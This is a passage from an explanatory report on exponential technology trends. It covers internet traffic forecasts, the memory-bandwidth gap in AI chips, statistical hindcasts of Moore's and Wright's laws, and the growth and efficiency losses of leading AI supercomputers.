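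Nielsen's law fails for ordinary users. Nielsen expected most people to lag two or three years behind high-end users, but the median American connection measured about 310 Mbit/s in March 2026, about eight years behind the law's trend for high-end users.

Growth in people's use of their connections has slowed much more than growth in the speeds on sale. Broadband Library's *The Boy Who Cried ‘Speed’* puts growth in bandwidth at roughly 40% a year in the 2000s, 30% in the 2010s and 10% since 2020. The research firm Strategy Analytics forecast that growth in home demand would fall from 34% in 2018 to 6% in 2030, partly because better video compression offsets the extra data that sharper pictures need. The firm concluded that most households would need no more than 300 Mbit/s until 2031, according to Telecompetitor's *Bandwidth Demand Forecast*.

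Some rules for the growth of network speed don't match the data given to support them. In IEEE Spectrum's *Edholm's Law of Bandwidth*, the president of AT&T Labs says data rates double every 18 months. The article supports this with the speed of home connections, which rose from 1,200 bit/s in 1980 to over 1 Mbit/s in 2001, about a thousandfold. Doubling every 18 months would have produced a 16,000-fold increase over those 21 years. The actual increase works out to a doubling about every 2.1 years.

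### The internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s executives, officials and analysts repeated that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, or every 100 days. Doubling every 100 days means growing about 12.5x a year. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* quotes Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US telecommunications regulator, who wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. In March 2000 the chairman of the London Internet Exchange said the doubling time was about 100 days, but his own organisation's statistics showed that it was more than 200.

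Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T, tried to measure the traffic. Carriers kept their figures private, so Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, estimated it for the end of 1997 in several ways:

- About 20 million home accounts were online for 25 hours a month and downloaded about 5 kbit/s while connected, or 1,000 terabytes (TB) a month in all. Offices had more computers than homes, so the total had to be at least 2,000 TB.
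- The five largest public exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, carried about 1,200 TB. The researchers assumed that half of all traffic never left its own network and that 40% of the rest crossed private connections. The exchange points then saw 30% of the total, which makes 4,000 TB.
- The carrier MCI reported about 740 TB. With a market share of 20% to 30%, that implies 2,500 to 3,700 TB.

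The shares were guesses, but the three methods roughly agree, and the second gave 1,800 TB for the middle of 1996. Traffic had therefore slightly more than doubled in eighteen months. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) extended the estimates for American backbones, the main long-distance lines, to 2000. The last two rows of the table come from *Challenges and Evolution of Optical Transport Networks* (Bell Labs, 2010) and *Internet Traffic Is Surging Worldwide* (Gaudiaut, 2026), which uses data from the International Telecommunication Union.

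| Period | Traffic | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | US backbones | 2.0x | 12 months |
| 1994–1996 | US backbones | 9.6x | 3.7 months |
| 1996–2000 | US backbones | 1.9x to 2.2x | 11 to 13 months |
| 2000–2010 | US network | 1.6x | 18 months |
| 2020–2025 | World, fixed and mobile | 1.2x | 4 years |

Internet traffic doubled about every 112 days only in 1995 and 1996. Extending a 100-day doubling from December 1996 to December 2000 would have produced a forecast of 37 million TB a month, when the actual figure was 20,000 to 35,000 TB. That forecast would have been at least 1,000 times too high after four years, whereas Hayes's disk forecast was 30 times too high after ten.

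Simple arithmetic would have shown that Internet traffic could not have kept doubling every three months. Odlyzko calculated that if it had done so from the end of 1994, each of 500 million users would have been moving 1.5 Mbit/s around the clock by the end of 2000. Most of them had modems with a top speed of 28 kbit/s and were online for less than an hour a day.

### Why people mistook a burst for a trend

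Good data on internet traffic became scarce just as its growth jumped. The US National Science Foundation funded the main backbone until the end of 1994, and the backbone's traffic was publicly recorded. Private carriers then took over and published almost nothing, and Coffman and Odlyzko's table has a question mark for 1995. Official figures were also out of date. Coffman and Odlyzko traced a US government report's claim of 1,000% annual growth to a study whose data ended in 1996.

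The claim may also have started as a statement about one company. Jessica Yu, a network engineer, recalled in a 2010 mailing-list discussion, *off-topic*, that it referred to the traffic of UUNet, which operated the largest backbone, over a limited period. Others may have confused traffic with capacity. In early 1998 UUNet's parent company said its link capacity was growing tenfold a year, while its internet revenue was doubling. Coffman and Odlyzko pointed out that prices had not fallen nearly enough to reconcile the two growth rates.

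The claim sounded plausible because many people believed that users would fill any new capacity at once. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States and announced that afternoon usage was already close to the new limit. But Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had grown by less than a third. On the Swiss academic network's link to the United States, traffic growth hardly changed when capacity jumped, and from 1996 to 2001 traffic grew 88% a year while capacity grew 165% a year.

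### What the error did to investment

James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fibre could not possibly keep up. Such a shortage would have made fibre owners a great deal of money. Coffman and Odlyzko attribute the telecom crash of 2000 to investors' discovery that capacity, installed and under construction, greatly exceeded traffic. Odlyzko is sure that the claim about traffic growth helped inflate optical networking share prices, but is less certain about its part in the wider technology bubble.

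Investors had also underestimated supply. In the same years, systems with many wavelengths multiplied what each fibre could carry, so companies needed far less new fibre than the traffic forecasts alone suggested. George Gilder, a technology writer popular with investors, did forecast rapid growth in supply. Galbi quotes his "law" that total bandwidth would triple every year for 25 years, an 850-billion-fold increase. World traffic in 2025 was at most about 37,000 times US backbone traffic at the end of 2000. Capacity exceeds traffic, but not by the factor of millions that Gilder's forecast would require.

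Coffman and Odlyzko argued that data traffic naturally doubled each year and would probably keep doing so for the rest of the decade. Annual doubling would have increased traffic 1,024-fold in ten years. At the 1.6x a year that Bell Labs later reported, traffic grew about 110-fold, so their forecast was about nine times too high. However, they used "doubling" loosely, for growth of anywhere from 70% to 150% a year, and a forecast based on 70% would have been less than twice too high.

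### Internet growth since the crash

International internet capacity grew 68% in 2008 and 40% in 2012, when it reached 77 Tbit/s, according to Cablefax's *Bad News, Good News for Global Internet Capacity*. Growth slowed to 28% in 2022, according to Data Centre Solutions' *Global Internet bandwidth rose by 28% in 2022, nearing 1 Pbps*, and to 23% in 2026. Had capacity kept growing 40% a year after 2012, it would have reached about 8,600 Tbit/s in 2026, 3.8 times the actual 2,259 Tbit/s. These figures exclude the private networks of cloud and content companies, which have grown faster. Mauldin (2025), in *International Bandwidth Demand Surpasses 6.4 Pbps*, tracks demand for international capacity more broadly and still finds a slowdown, from 45% growth in 2020 to 29% in 2024.

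Network companies still describe ordinary exponential growth as if it were speeding up. Arelion notes in *A connectivity milestone* that its traffic took 30 years to reach 100 Tbit/s and only two and a half more to reach 200. But any quantity that doubles at a constant rate adds as much in its latest doubling as in its whole earlier history. Arelion's traffic grew 1.32x a year in those two and a half years, well below the rate of the 1990s and 2000s.

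AI has not changed the trend so far. Backbone operators told Brodsky they had seen no great surge in public internet traffic from AI. AI traffic on fixed networks grew 90% in 2025, but it remained negligible next to video and social media.

### Calculation has outrun data movement

Slow data movement inside a computer limits the processor, a problem William Wulf and Sally McKee named the "memory wall" in 1995. A program might find 80% of its data in fast memory on the processor and fetch the other 20% from DRAM. If each fetch takes more than five processor cycles, the program spends its time waiting for data, and a faster processor would spend more cycles idle without finishing the program sooner.

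Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, fitted trends to about 20 years of server hardware. The ten-year column follows from their rates:

| Quantity | Growth every two years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak computing speed | 3.0x | 243x | 60,000x |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6x | 10x | 100x |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4x | 5.4x | 30x |

After ten years a processor can therefore do 23 times as many operations for each byte that arrives from memory, and 45 times as many for each byte from another chip. How much this matters depends on the program:

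speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

An AI model that writes text produces it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and reads all its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for each one. With 8-bit weights and one user, the chip does one multiplication and one addition for every byte it reads. Nvidia's H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it could perform at most 6.7 trillion operations a second, about 0.3% of its 8-bit peak. Serving many users together lets the chip reuse each weight it reads. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) explains that this only partly solves the problem, because the chip must also re-read a separate record of each user's conversation for every token.

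Gholami and colleagues measured the effect on an Intel processor. GPT-2, which writes text token by token, took far longer than BERT-Base, which processes a whole passage at once, although the two models are about the same size and needed similar numbers of operations.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

Nvidia's specifications for its leading chips show how the gap developed. Speeds are in trillions of 16-bit operations per second, and link bandwidth counts both directions of NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips.

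| Chip | Peak speed | Memory (TB/s) | Links (TB/s) | Operations per byte of memory bandwidth | Operations per byte of link bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 21 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 29 | 130 |
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 140 | 420 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 160 | 520 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 3.35 | 0.9 | 300 | 1,100 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 280 | 1,250 |

From 2016 to 2024 the gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth grew about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Gholami and colleagues' rates imply. More than half of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, came in a single step in 2017, when Nvidia added circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers. The gap only doubled over the next seven years, and it narrowed slightly from the H100 to the B200. The gap between computing speed and the bandwidth of links between chips grew about ninefold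 from 2016 to 2024, much less than the 21-fold that the long-run rates imply.

When Nvidia presented Rubin, Blackwell's successor, in January 2026, it specified 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s of link bandwidth, 2.75 and 2 times the B200's figures. It gave Rubin's 4-bit training speed as 3.5 times Blackwell's. The ratio of training speed to memory bandwidth therefore grows by about a quarter in two years, whereas at the long-run rate it would almost double.

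Counting in bytes also exaggerates the gap when part of the extra speed comes from shorter number formats. The H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, but each number takes half as many bytes, so memory delivers twice as many numbers per second. The chip performs about 590 operations for each number it can fetch in either format.

Bandwidth has kept up better than before largely because chipmakers pay more for it. High-bandwidth memory connects to the processor through thousands of short wires, which is part of why it is so expensive. Moving data farther also takes more energy. Patel and Singh cite figures for an older manufacturing process in which fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation takes only a few.

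Bandwidth falls sharply beyond the group of chips that NVLink connects. An 800 Gbit/s network link carries 0.2 TB/s counting both directions, a ninth of the B200's NVLink bandwidth, and these slower links reduce the useful speed of a large cluster. Nvidia has responded by enlarging the group, from 8 chips in a typical H100 server to 72 in a Blackwell rack.

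## Statistical tests of exponential forecasts

People remember Moore's forecast of 65,000 components because it came close and Hayes's forecast of a 120 TB disk because it failed badly, so neither shows how large an ordinary error is. To measure that, a few research teams have applied the same forecasting rules to dozens of technologies, mainly by hindcasting. They pick a past year, fit the rule only to data from before that year, forecast the years that followed, and compare the forecasts with what happened. They then repeat this from every other possible starting year.

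Hindcasting measures how far off an exponential forecast usually is. An older dispute is about whether computing has grown exponentially at all.

### Kurzweil, Tuomi and the meaning of "exponential"

Ray Kurzweil went further than Moore in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, calling the growth of technology "double" exponential, meaning that the rate of growth itself grows exponentially. His critic Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that Moore's law had never been valid, even for transistors. He thought it had survived because people kept changing what it referred to, from components per chip to processing power to the cost of computing, and chose their evidence afterwards.

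Tuomi plotted all of Intel's microprocessors up to the Pentium III, whereas most charts show only a selection. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. The counts then jumped when Intel moved fast memory onto the processor chip. In 1998 that change alone took the Celeron from 7.5 million to 19 million transistors within a few months.

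Tuomi also checked the popular version of the law, a doubling every 18 months. Starting from the 2,250 transistors of Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, it gives about 1.5 billion in 2000, when the Pentium 4 had 42 million. Doubling every two years gives 52 million. Tuomi treated the ten-million shortfall as evidence against the law, but a forecast that is a quarter too high after 29 years and a 19,000-fold increase is very good. The accuracy depends on the year checked, though, since the two-year forecast for 1997 was about 2.5 times too high.

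Kurzweil replied by comparing two computers he had used. One, at MIT in 1967, ran a quarter of a million instructions a second and cost several million dollars. The other ran a billion and cost $2,000. The comparison shows that computing per dollar had grown by a factor of millions, but not whether it grew steadily, because an exponential curve fits any two points exactly. Muehlhauser and Rieber pointed out in 2014 that Tuomi used "exponential" strictly and Kurzweil used it loosely. Extrapolation relies on the strict meaning, since it assumes that the past rate will continue.

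### Testing for a constant rate

The 2011 study by Nagy and colleagues, which rejected a constant growth rate for computing per dollar, also tested five other series from Koh and Magee's data. The six series measure storage per unit of volume, transmission speed and calculation speed, each with and without cost taken into account. Five of them go back to the nineteenth century, and all six include only record performances.

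Growth is faster than exponential if the doubling time keeps getting shorter, so that the line on a logarithmic chart bends upwards. The researchers fitted a family of curves that includes this case:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here α and β set the level and slope, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential, e^(α + βt). If λ is negative, the doubling time falls by 0.69 × |λ| years every year. For example, if λ = −0.05 and the doubling time is now two years, it would fall by about four months per decade and reach zero after 58 years, when the curve would go to infinity.

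Testing whether growth was exponential then means testing whether λ could be zero. In all six series, λ was statistically significantly below zero. The fit allowed for the tendency of deviations from the trend to be similar in neighbouring years. Otherwise, one long stretch of good years would count as many separate pieces of evidence.

A second test compared the single exponential with two exponentials joined at a break, with the break date estimated from the data. The single exponential again did worse in all six series. Nagy and colleagues then ranked the alternatives with a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-part curve scored better than the smoothly accelerating one in five of the six series, and Kurzweil's double exponential scored worse than the smooth curve in four. The researchers considered these differences too small to pick a best curve. Kurzweil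 was therefore right that growth had sped up over the long run, but the data do not show that his curve describes it best.

All of these fits describe past data. Extending any of the accelerating curves would have given a worse forecast of computing per dollar in the 2010s than a plain exponential.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) argues that record performance follows a steady exponential in the long run, and that apparent flattenings are short stretches of a noisy trend. Its evidence includes Nordhaus's history of computing, although Nordhaus found a sharp break around 1944 and very different rates in the decades since.

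### Moore's law against Wright's law

Moore's law makes progress depend on time alone. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building airplanes, proposed that it depends on how many units have been made:

cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Every doubling of cumulative production then cuts the cost by the same percentage (29% if w = 0.5). The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) hindcast both laws and four others on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data on inflation-adjusted unit cost.

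Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. A law proposed by Nordhaus, which combined time and production, fitted past data well but made large and erratic errors on new data, a sign that it had fitted noise.

An argument by the economist Devendra Sahal explains why Moore's and Wright's laws perform so alike. Suppose that cost falls as e^(−rt) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt). Solving the second expression for t and putting the result into the first gives

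cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−r/g)

This is Wright's law with w = r/g. In almost all of the 62 cases, cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, and the measured values of w clustered tightly around r/g. Data like these can hardly show whether time or production drives the cost.

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5x a year and performance per dollar 1.49x. If both rates had held for long enough, the Wright's law exponent w would be about 0.44, and each doubling of cumulative production would cut the cost of computing by 26%. If cumulative production then grew only 1.5x a year, Moore's law would still forecast 1.49x more performance per dollar each year, or 54x in a decade. Wright's law would forecast 1.19x a year, or 6x in a decade.

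Later hindcasts have not settled whether Moore's law or Wright's law forecasts better. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law again did only slightly better, and the errors of the two laws usually had the same sign and a similar size. Agreement between their forecasts is therefore only weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

In November 2026, Baumgärtner and Farmer still called the choice between Moore's law and Wright's law an open question in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* If solar and wind kept growing at their current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Solar electricity in 2050 would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law, but $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible growth scenarios.

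### Why forecast errors grow with the horizon

A fitted trend line treats a year of unusually slow progress as a temporary dip, after which the cost returns to the line. Farmer and Lafond instead model cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

ln(cost this year) = ln(cost last year) + μ + n

Here μ, the drift, is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecast for T years ahead is the latest cost plus T times the estimate of μ, which is the average yearly change over the past m years. This forecast can be wrong in two ways.

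First, new shocks arrive. There are T of them, each with variance K², and the variances of independent shocks add up to K²T.

Second, the estimate of μ contains error from past shocks. It is the average of m yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies this error by T, which multiplies its variance by T² and gives K²T²/m.

Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

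variance of the forecast error = K² (T + T²/m)

The first term is larger when the horizon is shorter than the data record, and the second is larger when the horizon is longer. If K also has to be estimated from the same m years, the average squared error relative to that estimate rises by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for m = 5 and almost 1 for m = 37.

Farmer and Lafond's series for the price of a transistor covers 38 years, or 37 yearly changes. The logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.50 a year, so a dollar bought 1.65 times as many transistors each year. The standard deviation of the yearly changes, K, was 0.24. For a ten-year forecast, the variance of the error in the log price is 0.24² × (10 + 100/37) = 0.73. The square root is 0.86, so a typical forecast is too high or too low by a factor of e^0.86, or about 2.4.

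| Horizon | Forecast gain in transistors per dollar | Variance of log error | Typical error | Years early or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12x | 0.33 | 1.8x | 1.1 |
| 10 years | 150x | 0.73 | 2.4x | 1.7 |
| 20 years | 22,000x | 1.77 | 3.8x | 2.7 |

"Typical" here means one standard deviation, so about a third of forecasts should miss by more. With only five years of data, the 20-year error would be 11x instead of 3.8x. Hayes had five years of data when he forecast disk capacity ten years ahead in 2002. Using the noise in disk prices (K = 0.32) as a stand-in, the formula gives a typical error of about 6x. His forecast missed by a factor of thirty, or about two standard deviations, so he was unlucky, but his method was also likely to miss by a lot.

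Technologies that improve faster also tend to be noisier. Across Farmer and Lafond's data, the noise K was about three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, plus a small constant. Forecasts for fast-improving computer hardware therefore miss by much larger factors than forecasts for slow-improving chemicals, but the errors are much closer when measured in years early or late.

### How well the predicted errors matched real ones

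Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. To maximize the number of forecasts, they based each one on only five yearly changes, which gave 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years. To compare technologies as different as transistors and milk, they divided each error by the K estimated for that technology at the time of the forecast.

The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. A year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another, so the shocks are not independent. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this, and with a value of 0.63 the predicted errors agreed with the actual ones at nearly every horizon. For the transistor series, the correction raises the typical error to 2.1x at five years, 3.2x at ten and 6.1x at twenty.

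They chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, so the agreement in size is not independent confirmation. Estimates from the price series were about 0.25, which the tests rejected. The better evidence is that a single value fit the errors across twenty horizons and that the spread of the errors also had the predicted shape.

Hindcast errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond increased m, the number of years used to estimate each trend, from 4 to 16, which favours using a long record. The errors fell about as much as they should if each technology's underlying rate is constant. For disks in 2014, however, the recent rate gave much better forecasts than the long-run average. At horizons beyond 11 years, technologies tended to improve more slowly than forecast, although few series are long enough to test this well.

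Farmer and Lafond projected that the cost of solar modules, $0.82 per watt in 2013, would keep falling by about 10% a year, which gives about 30 cents for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the 2023 cost at 26 cents in 2020 dollars, or slightly less in 2013 dollars. The formula, with the correction, gives a typical error of a factor of two after ten years, so this forecast was more accurate than expected.

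*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes two more tests. In the first, Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the counts up to 2018. All the new chips fell inside the predicted range, but this was an easier test because four years is a short horizon after 44 years of data. The second, from 2021, compared expert judgement, Moore's law and Wright's law on six energy technologies. Every method tended to predict slower cost reductions than actually happened, the opposite of the long-horizon bias that Farmer and Lafond found.

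### What the tests leave out

Researchers can test forecasts only for technologies with years of recorded prices. Nagy and colleagues included every technology they could find with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data in the same unit. Products that failed early rarely have such records. Farmer and Lafond then dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen. Among them were crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They decided which technologies to drop using each complete series, which a forecaster at the time would not have had.

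Farmer and Lafond repeated the test on random halves of the 53 technologies and got much the same result, but this check cannot reveal a bias shared by the whole collection. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals and only four are hardware (transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes). Many of the chemical series also end in 1972, when the book they come from was published, so they miss the 1973 oil shock.

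The formula also assumes that the drift never changes. If the annual drift shifts by Δ, the forecast is off by an extra Δ × T, however many years of data went into it. The chip industry's 2003 roadmap projected that clock speeds would grow 22% a year, and they grew less than 2%. Over thirteen years, that difference alone produces the tenfold miss. Farmer and Lafond point out that their data contain such shifts too, but that these are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That holds on average across many technologies, but it does not help someone who needs a forecast for just one.

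Trends for different chips may also break together, since the chips depend on the same manufacturing advances. *Measuring Moore's Law*, a chapter from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds signs that prices have fallen more slowly for memory, for chips that contract manufacturers make to order, and for Intel's processors. Pooling forecasts for many technologies averages out their independent errors, but forecasts for different chips could all be wrong at the same time.

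Trends that follow Wright's law can also break. *From Sputnik to Starship*, published in July 2026, finds that each doubling of payload has cut the cost of space launches by more since about 2010 than it did before. Its central forecast is that the cost will fall from about $3,800 per kilogram today to $300 in 2040, assuming that the payload sent to orbit keeps growing 13.3% a year, the average since 2010.

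Prices can also jump far more than the model allows. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of DRAM fell by about a third a year, with K = 0.38. TrendForce's contract prices rose about 5.3x in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to about eight times the level implied by that trend. That is an error of more than five standard deviations, which is practically impossible under the model. The model uses annual averages, which would smooth the jump somewhat. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of such extreme errors, but their DRAM series predates the current shortage.

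These studies tested forecasts of unit cost, not of how many units people buy. Farmer and Lafond suspected that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path, and they had no error formula for production. The number of chips in a large machine and the money spent on it depend on budgets, so a K measured from transistor prices can't be used to estimate how far forecasts of either could miss.

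## How chip trends combine into the growth of a cluster

The speed of a large machine depends on how many chips its owner buys, how fast each chip is, and how much of that speed programs can use:

cluster speed = number of chips × peak speed per chip × fraction usefully employed

Growth factors multiply just as the quantities themselves do. If the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grow 1.6x a year and the useful fraction stays the same, cluster speed grows 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56x a year. That is 156% annual growth, more than the 120% obtained by adding the two 60% rates. At these rates, the number of chips and the speed of each chip each double about every 18 months, while cluster speed doubles about every nine months.

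### Chips, cost and power in leading AI machines

A cluster's peak speed is its number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, as two machines in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues show. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had 7.2 times as many chips as Summit, the leader in 2019, and each chip was 7.9 times as fast, so its peak speed was 57 times as high. China's Sunway OceanLight of 2021 had nearly four times as many chips as Summit but only 1.7 times its speed, because its chips were slower.

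The trends fitted to all the leading machines from 2019 to early 2025 are:

| Quantity | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (16-bit) | 2.5x | 2.4x–2.7x |
| Number of chips | 1.6x | 1.5x–1.8x |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.6x | 1.5x–1.7x |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9x | 1.8x–2.1x |
| Power | 2.0x | 1.6x–2.2x |
| Peak speed per watt | 1.34x | 1.25x–1.43x |

Cost and power are products as well:

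hardware cost = number of chips × price per chip × overhead for servers and network

power = number of chips × power per chip × overhead for servers and network × overhead for the building

Dividing one growth factor by another gives rates that the table omits. As chips got faster, cost per chip also grew 1.9 / 1.6 = 1.19x a year, and power per chip grew 1.25x. Speed per dollar grew 2.5 / 1.9 = 1.32x a year. The rates are not fully consistent because the researchers fitted each one separately. Multiplying power growth by efficiency growth gives 2.0 × 1.34 = 2.68x a year for speed, slightly more than the 2.5x they measured.

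Pilz and colleagues had to estimate power for 85% of the machines. For Colossus, they multiplied 200,000 chips by 700 watts each, by 2.03 for the processors, switches and storage around the chips, and by 1.10 for cooling and power conversion, which gives about 313 MW. They used the same 2.03 for every machine, so an error in it would make all the power figures wrong by the same percentage without changing the growth rate, unless the true value changed over the years. Their factor for cooling and power conversion fell from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025, an improvement of less than 2% a year, so almost all of the gain in speed per watt came from better chips.

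### How the researchers found the machines

No public register of AI supercomputers exists, so Pilz and colleagues searched for them. They counted a system if it stood on one campus, used chips suited to training AI models, and was at least 1% as fast as the fastest such system when it started up. Their software ran Google searches for terms such as "GPU cluster", covering 12 days at a time from January 2019 to March 2025. The language model GPT-4o extracted names and chip counts from over 20,000 web pages, yielding about 2,500 possible systems, which the researchers checked by hand. They also used the TOP500 list, Epoch AI's database of AI models and searches by two Chinese-language analysts.

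The search returned 825 entries. Removing duplicates, planned machines, doubtful cases and systems outside the definition left 470, of which 389 had started up since 2019. The growth rates are based on only the 57 leading machines among these.

The researchers estimate that their dataset covers 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage varied widely, from none of Apple's capacity to about 43% of Meta's, and from less than 4% of Google's TPUs to 20% to 37% of all Nvidia H100 chips. The growth rates depend only on the leading machines, so missing small machines hardly affects them, but missing leaders could. Governments publicise their machines much more than companies do, and they owned most of the leaders in 2019 but few in 2025. The dataset may therefore miss more of the recent leaders than of the early ones, in which case true growth was faster than 2.5x a year.

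The cost data are less reliable than the speed data. The researchers estimate that 90% of their cost figures are within a factor of three of the true cost. Summit cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars and Colossus about $7 billion. Colossus provided only 1.6 times as much speed per dollar as Summit, while six years of growth at 1.32x a year would have given more than five times as much. Oak Ridge may have paid little more than half price for Summit's chips, which would explain part of the gap.

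### If money or power stops growing

Freezing one input and letting the others continue shows how much of the growth depends on it. These are the results over five years:

| Fixed for five years | Growth in speed per year | Total growth in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5x | 98x |
| Number of chips | 1.6x | 10x |
| Power | 1.34x | 4.3x |
| Hardware budget | 1.32x | 4x |

A cluster built five years later with the same number of chips is ten times as fast, but it costs 2.4 times as much and needs three times as much power. With the same budget, the owner can buy only about 40% as many chips, so the new cluster is about four times as fast as the old one.

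The tenfold gain from a fixed number of chips may also be too optimistic. It assumes that builders can keep gaining by choosing better chips than most buyers do, but they can't once they already buy the best chip available. If speed instead grew 1.38x a year, the rate for AI chips in general, it would grow 5x in five years.

On a logarithmic scale, bigger budgets account for about 70% of the growth in the speed of the largest machines. If spending on these machines stopped growing, their speed would double every two and a half years instead of every nine months. A partial slowdown would also have a large effect. If budgets grew 1.2x a year instead of 1.9x, speed would grow 1.58x a year, or 10x in five years.

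Anyone who extends the 2.5x line for five years therefore assumes that somebody will spend 25 times as much on a single machine and supply it with 32 times as much power. Pilz and colleagues used this reasoning to project a $200 billion, 9 GW machine in 2030, and they expected power to become the main constraint. But limited power at one site doesn't necessarily limit the size of a training run, because a company can link machines in different places. Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 this way, and OpenAI reportedly did the same with GPT-4.5.

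The freezing calculation assumes that the inputs don't affect each other, but they probably do. If all buyers froze their budgets, chipmakers would earn less and might spend less on research, which would slow the growth of speed per dollar too. Chipmakers might also cut their prices to keep customers, which would temporarily speed up that growth.

### How large machines lose speed

The 2.5x rate measures peak speed, so it excludes the third factor, the fraction of the peak that programs use. When Pilz and colleagues compare machines with the training runs done on them, they assume that training uses 40% of the peak in every year. Several kinds of loss grow with machine size and could lower that fraction.

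One is the work that chips can't share. By Amdahl's law, if a share s of a program has to run one step after another, the useful fraction of N chips is

useful fraction = 1 / (1 + s × (N − 1))

If one part in 100,000 of a job cannot be split among chips, Amdahl's law implies that a cluster of 200,000 chips uses only a third of its capacity. A cluster of two million chips uses less than 5% and finishes the job only 1.4 times as fast. To use 90% of 200,000 chips, the part that cannot be split must be below about one part in 1.8 million. In practice, people give larger machines larger problems, and the part that cannot be split usually grows more slowly than the rest. The law therefore underestimates the speedup for a company that trains a bigger model on its new machine, but it applies to anyone who wants to finish the same job faster.

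Clusters also lose performance to communication. Chips that train a model together each process some of the data, then exchange results before the next step. Suppose a step takes nine seconds of calculation and one second of exchange, so calculation takes up 90% of the time. After five years of 1.6x annual growth in chip speed, the calculation takes 0.86 seconds. The bandwidth between chips has grown more slowly, by about 1.4x every two years in the data of Gholami and colleagues, so the exchange still takes 0.43 seconds. Calculation now takes up only 67% of the time, and a step finishes 7.8 times as fast instead of 10.5 times.

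Engineers can avoid much of this loss by giving each chip more work between exchanges of data, by calculating and exchanging data at the same time, or by buying a better network. Pilz and colleagues put the network between servers at 19% of a machine's hardware cost, and they cite an estimate that replacing an inadequate network costs 10% to 20% of the machine's price. Some of the loss therefore shows up as higher cost instead of lower speed.

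Failures also become more frequent as machines grow. If each chip, with its share of the cables and servers, broke down once in five years on average, a machine of Summit's size would have a failure about every 95 minutes and one of Colossus's size about every 13 minutes. In the simplest kind of training, one failure stops every chip, and the job restarts from its last saved copy. Saving takes time as well, so the share of time lost is

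lost share = C / τ + τ / (2M)

where C is the time one save takes, τ the time between saves and M the average time between failures. The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost in failures, each of which destroys half an interval's work on average. The loss is smallest when τ is the square root of 2CM. If a save takes ten seconds, the best interval for the Colossus-sized machine is about two minutes, and the machine loses 16% of its time, before counting the restarts. The Summit-sized machine loses 6%. The loss grows with the square root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips lose about three times as large a share. The failure rate and saving time here are only illustrations, and operators reduce the loss by keeping spare chips ready and by letting the remaining chips carry on after a failure.

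### The same machine on two benchmarks

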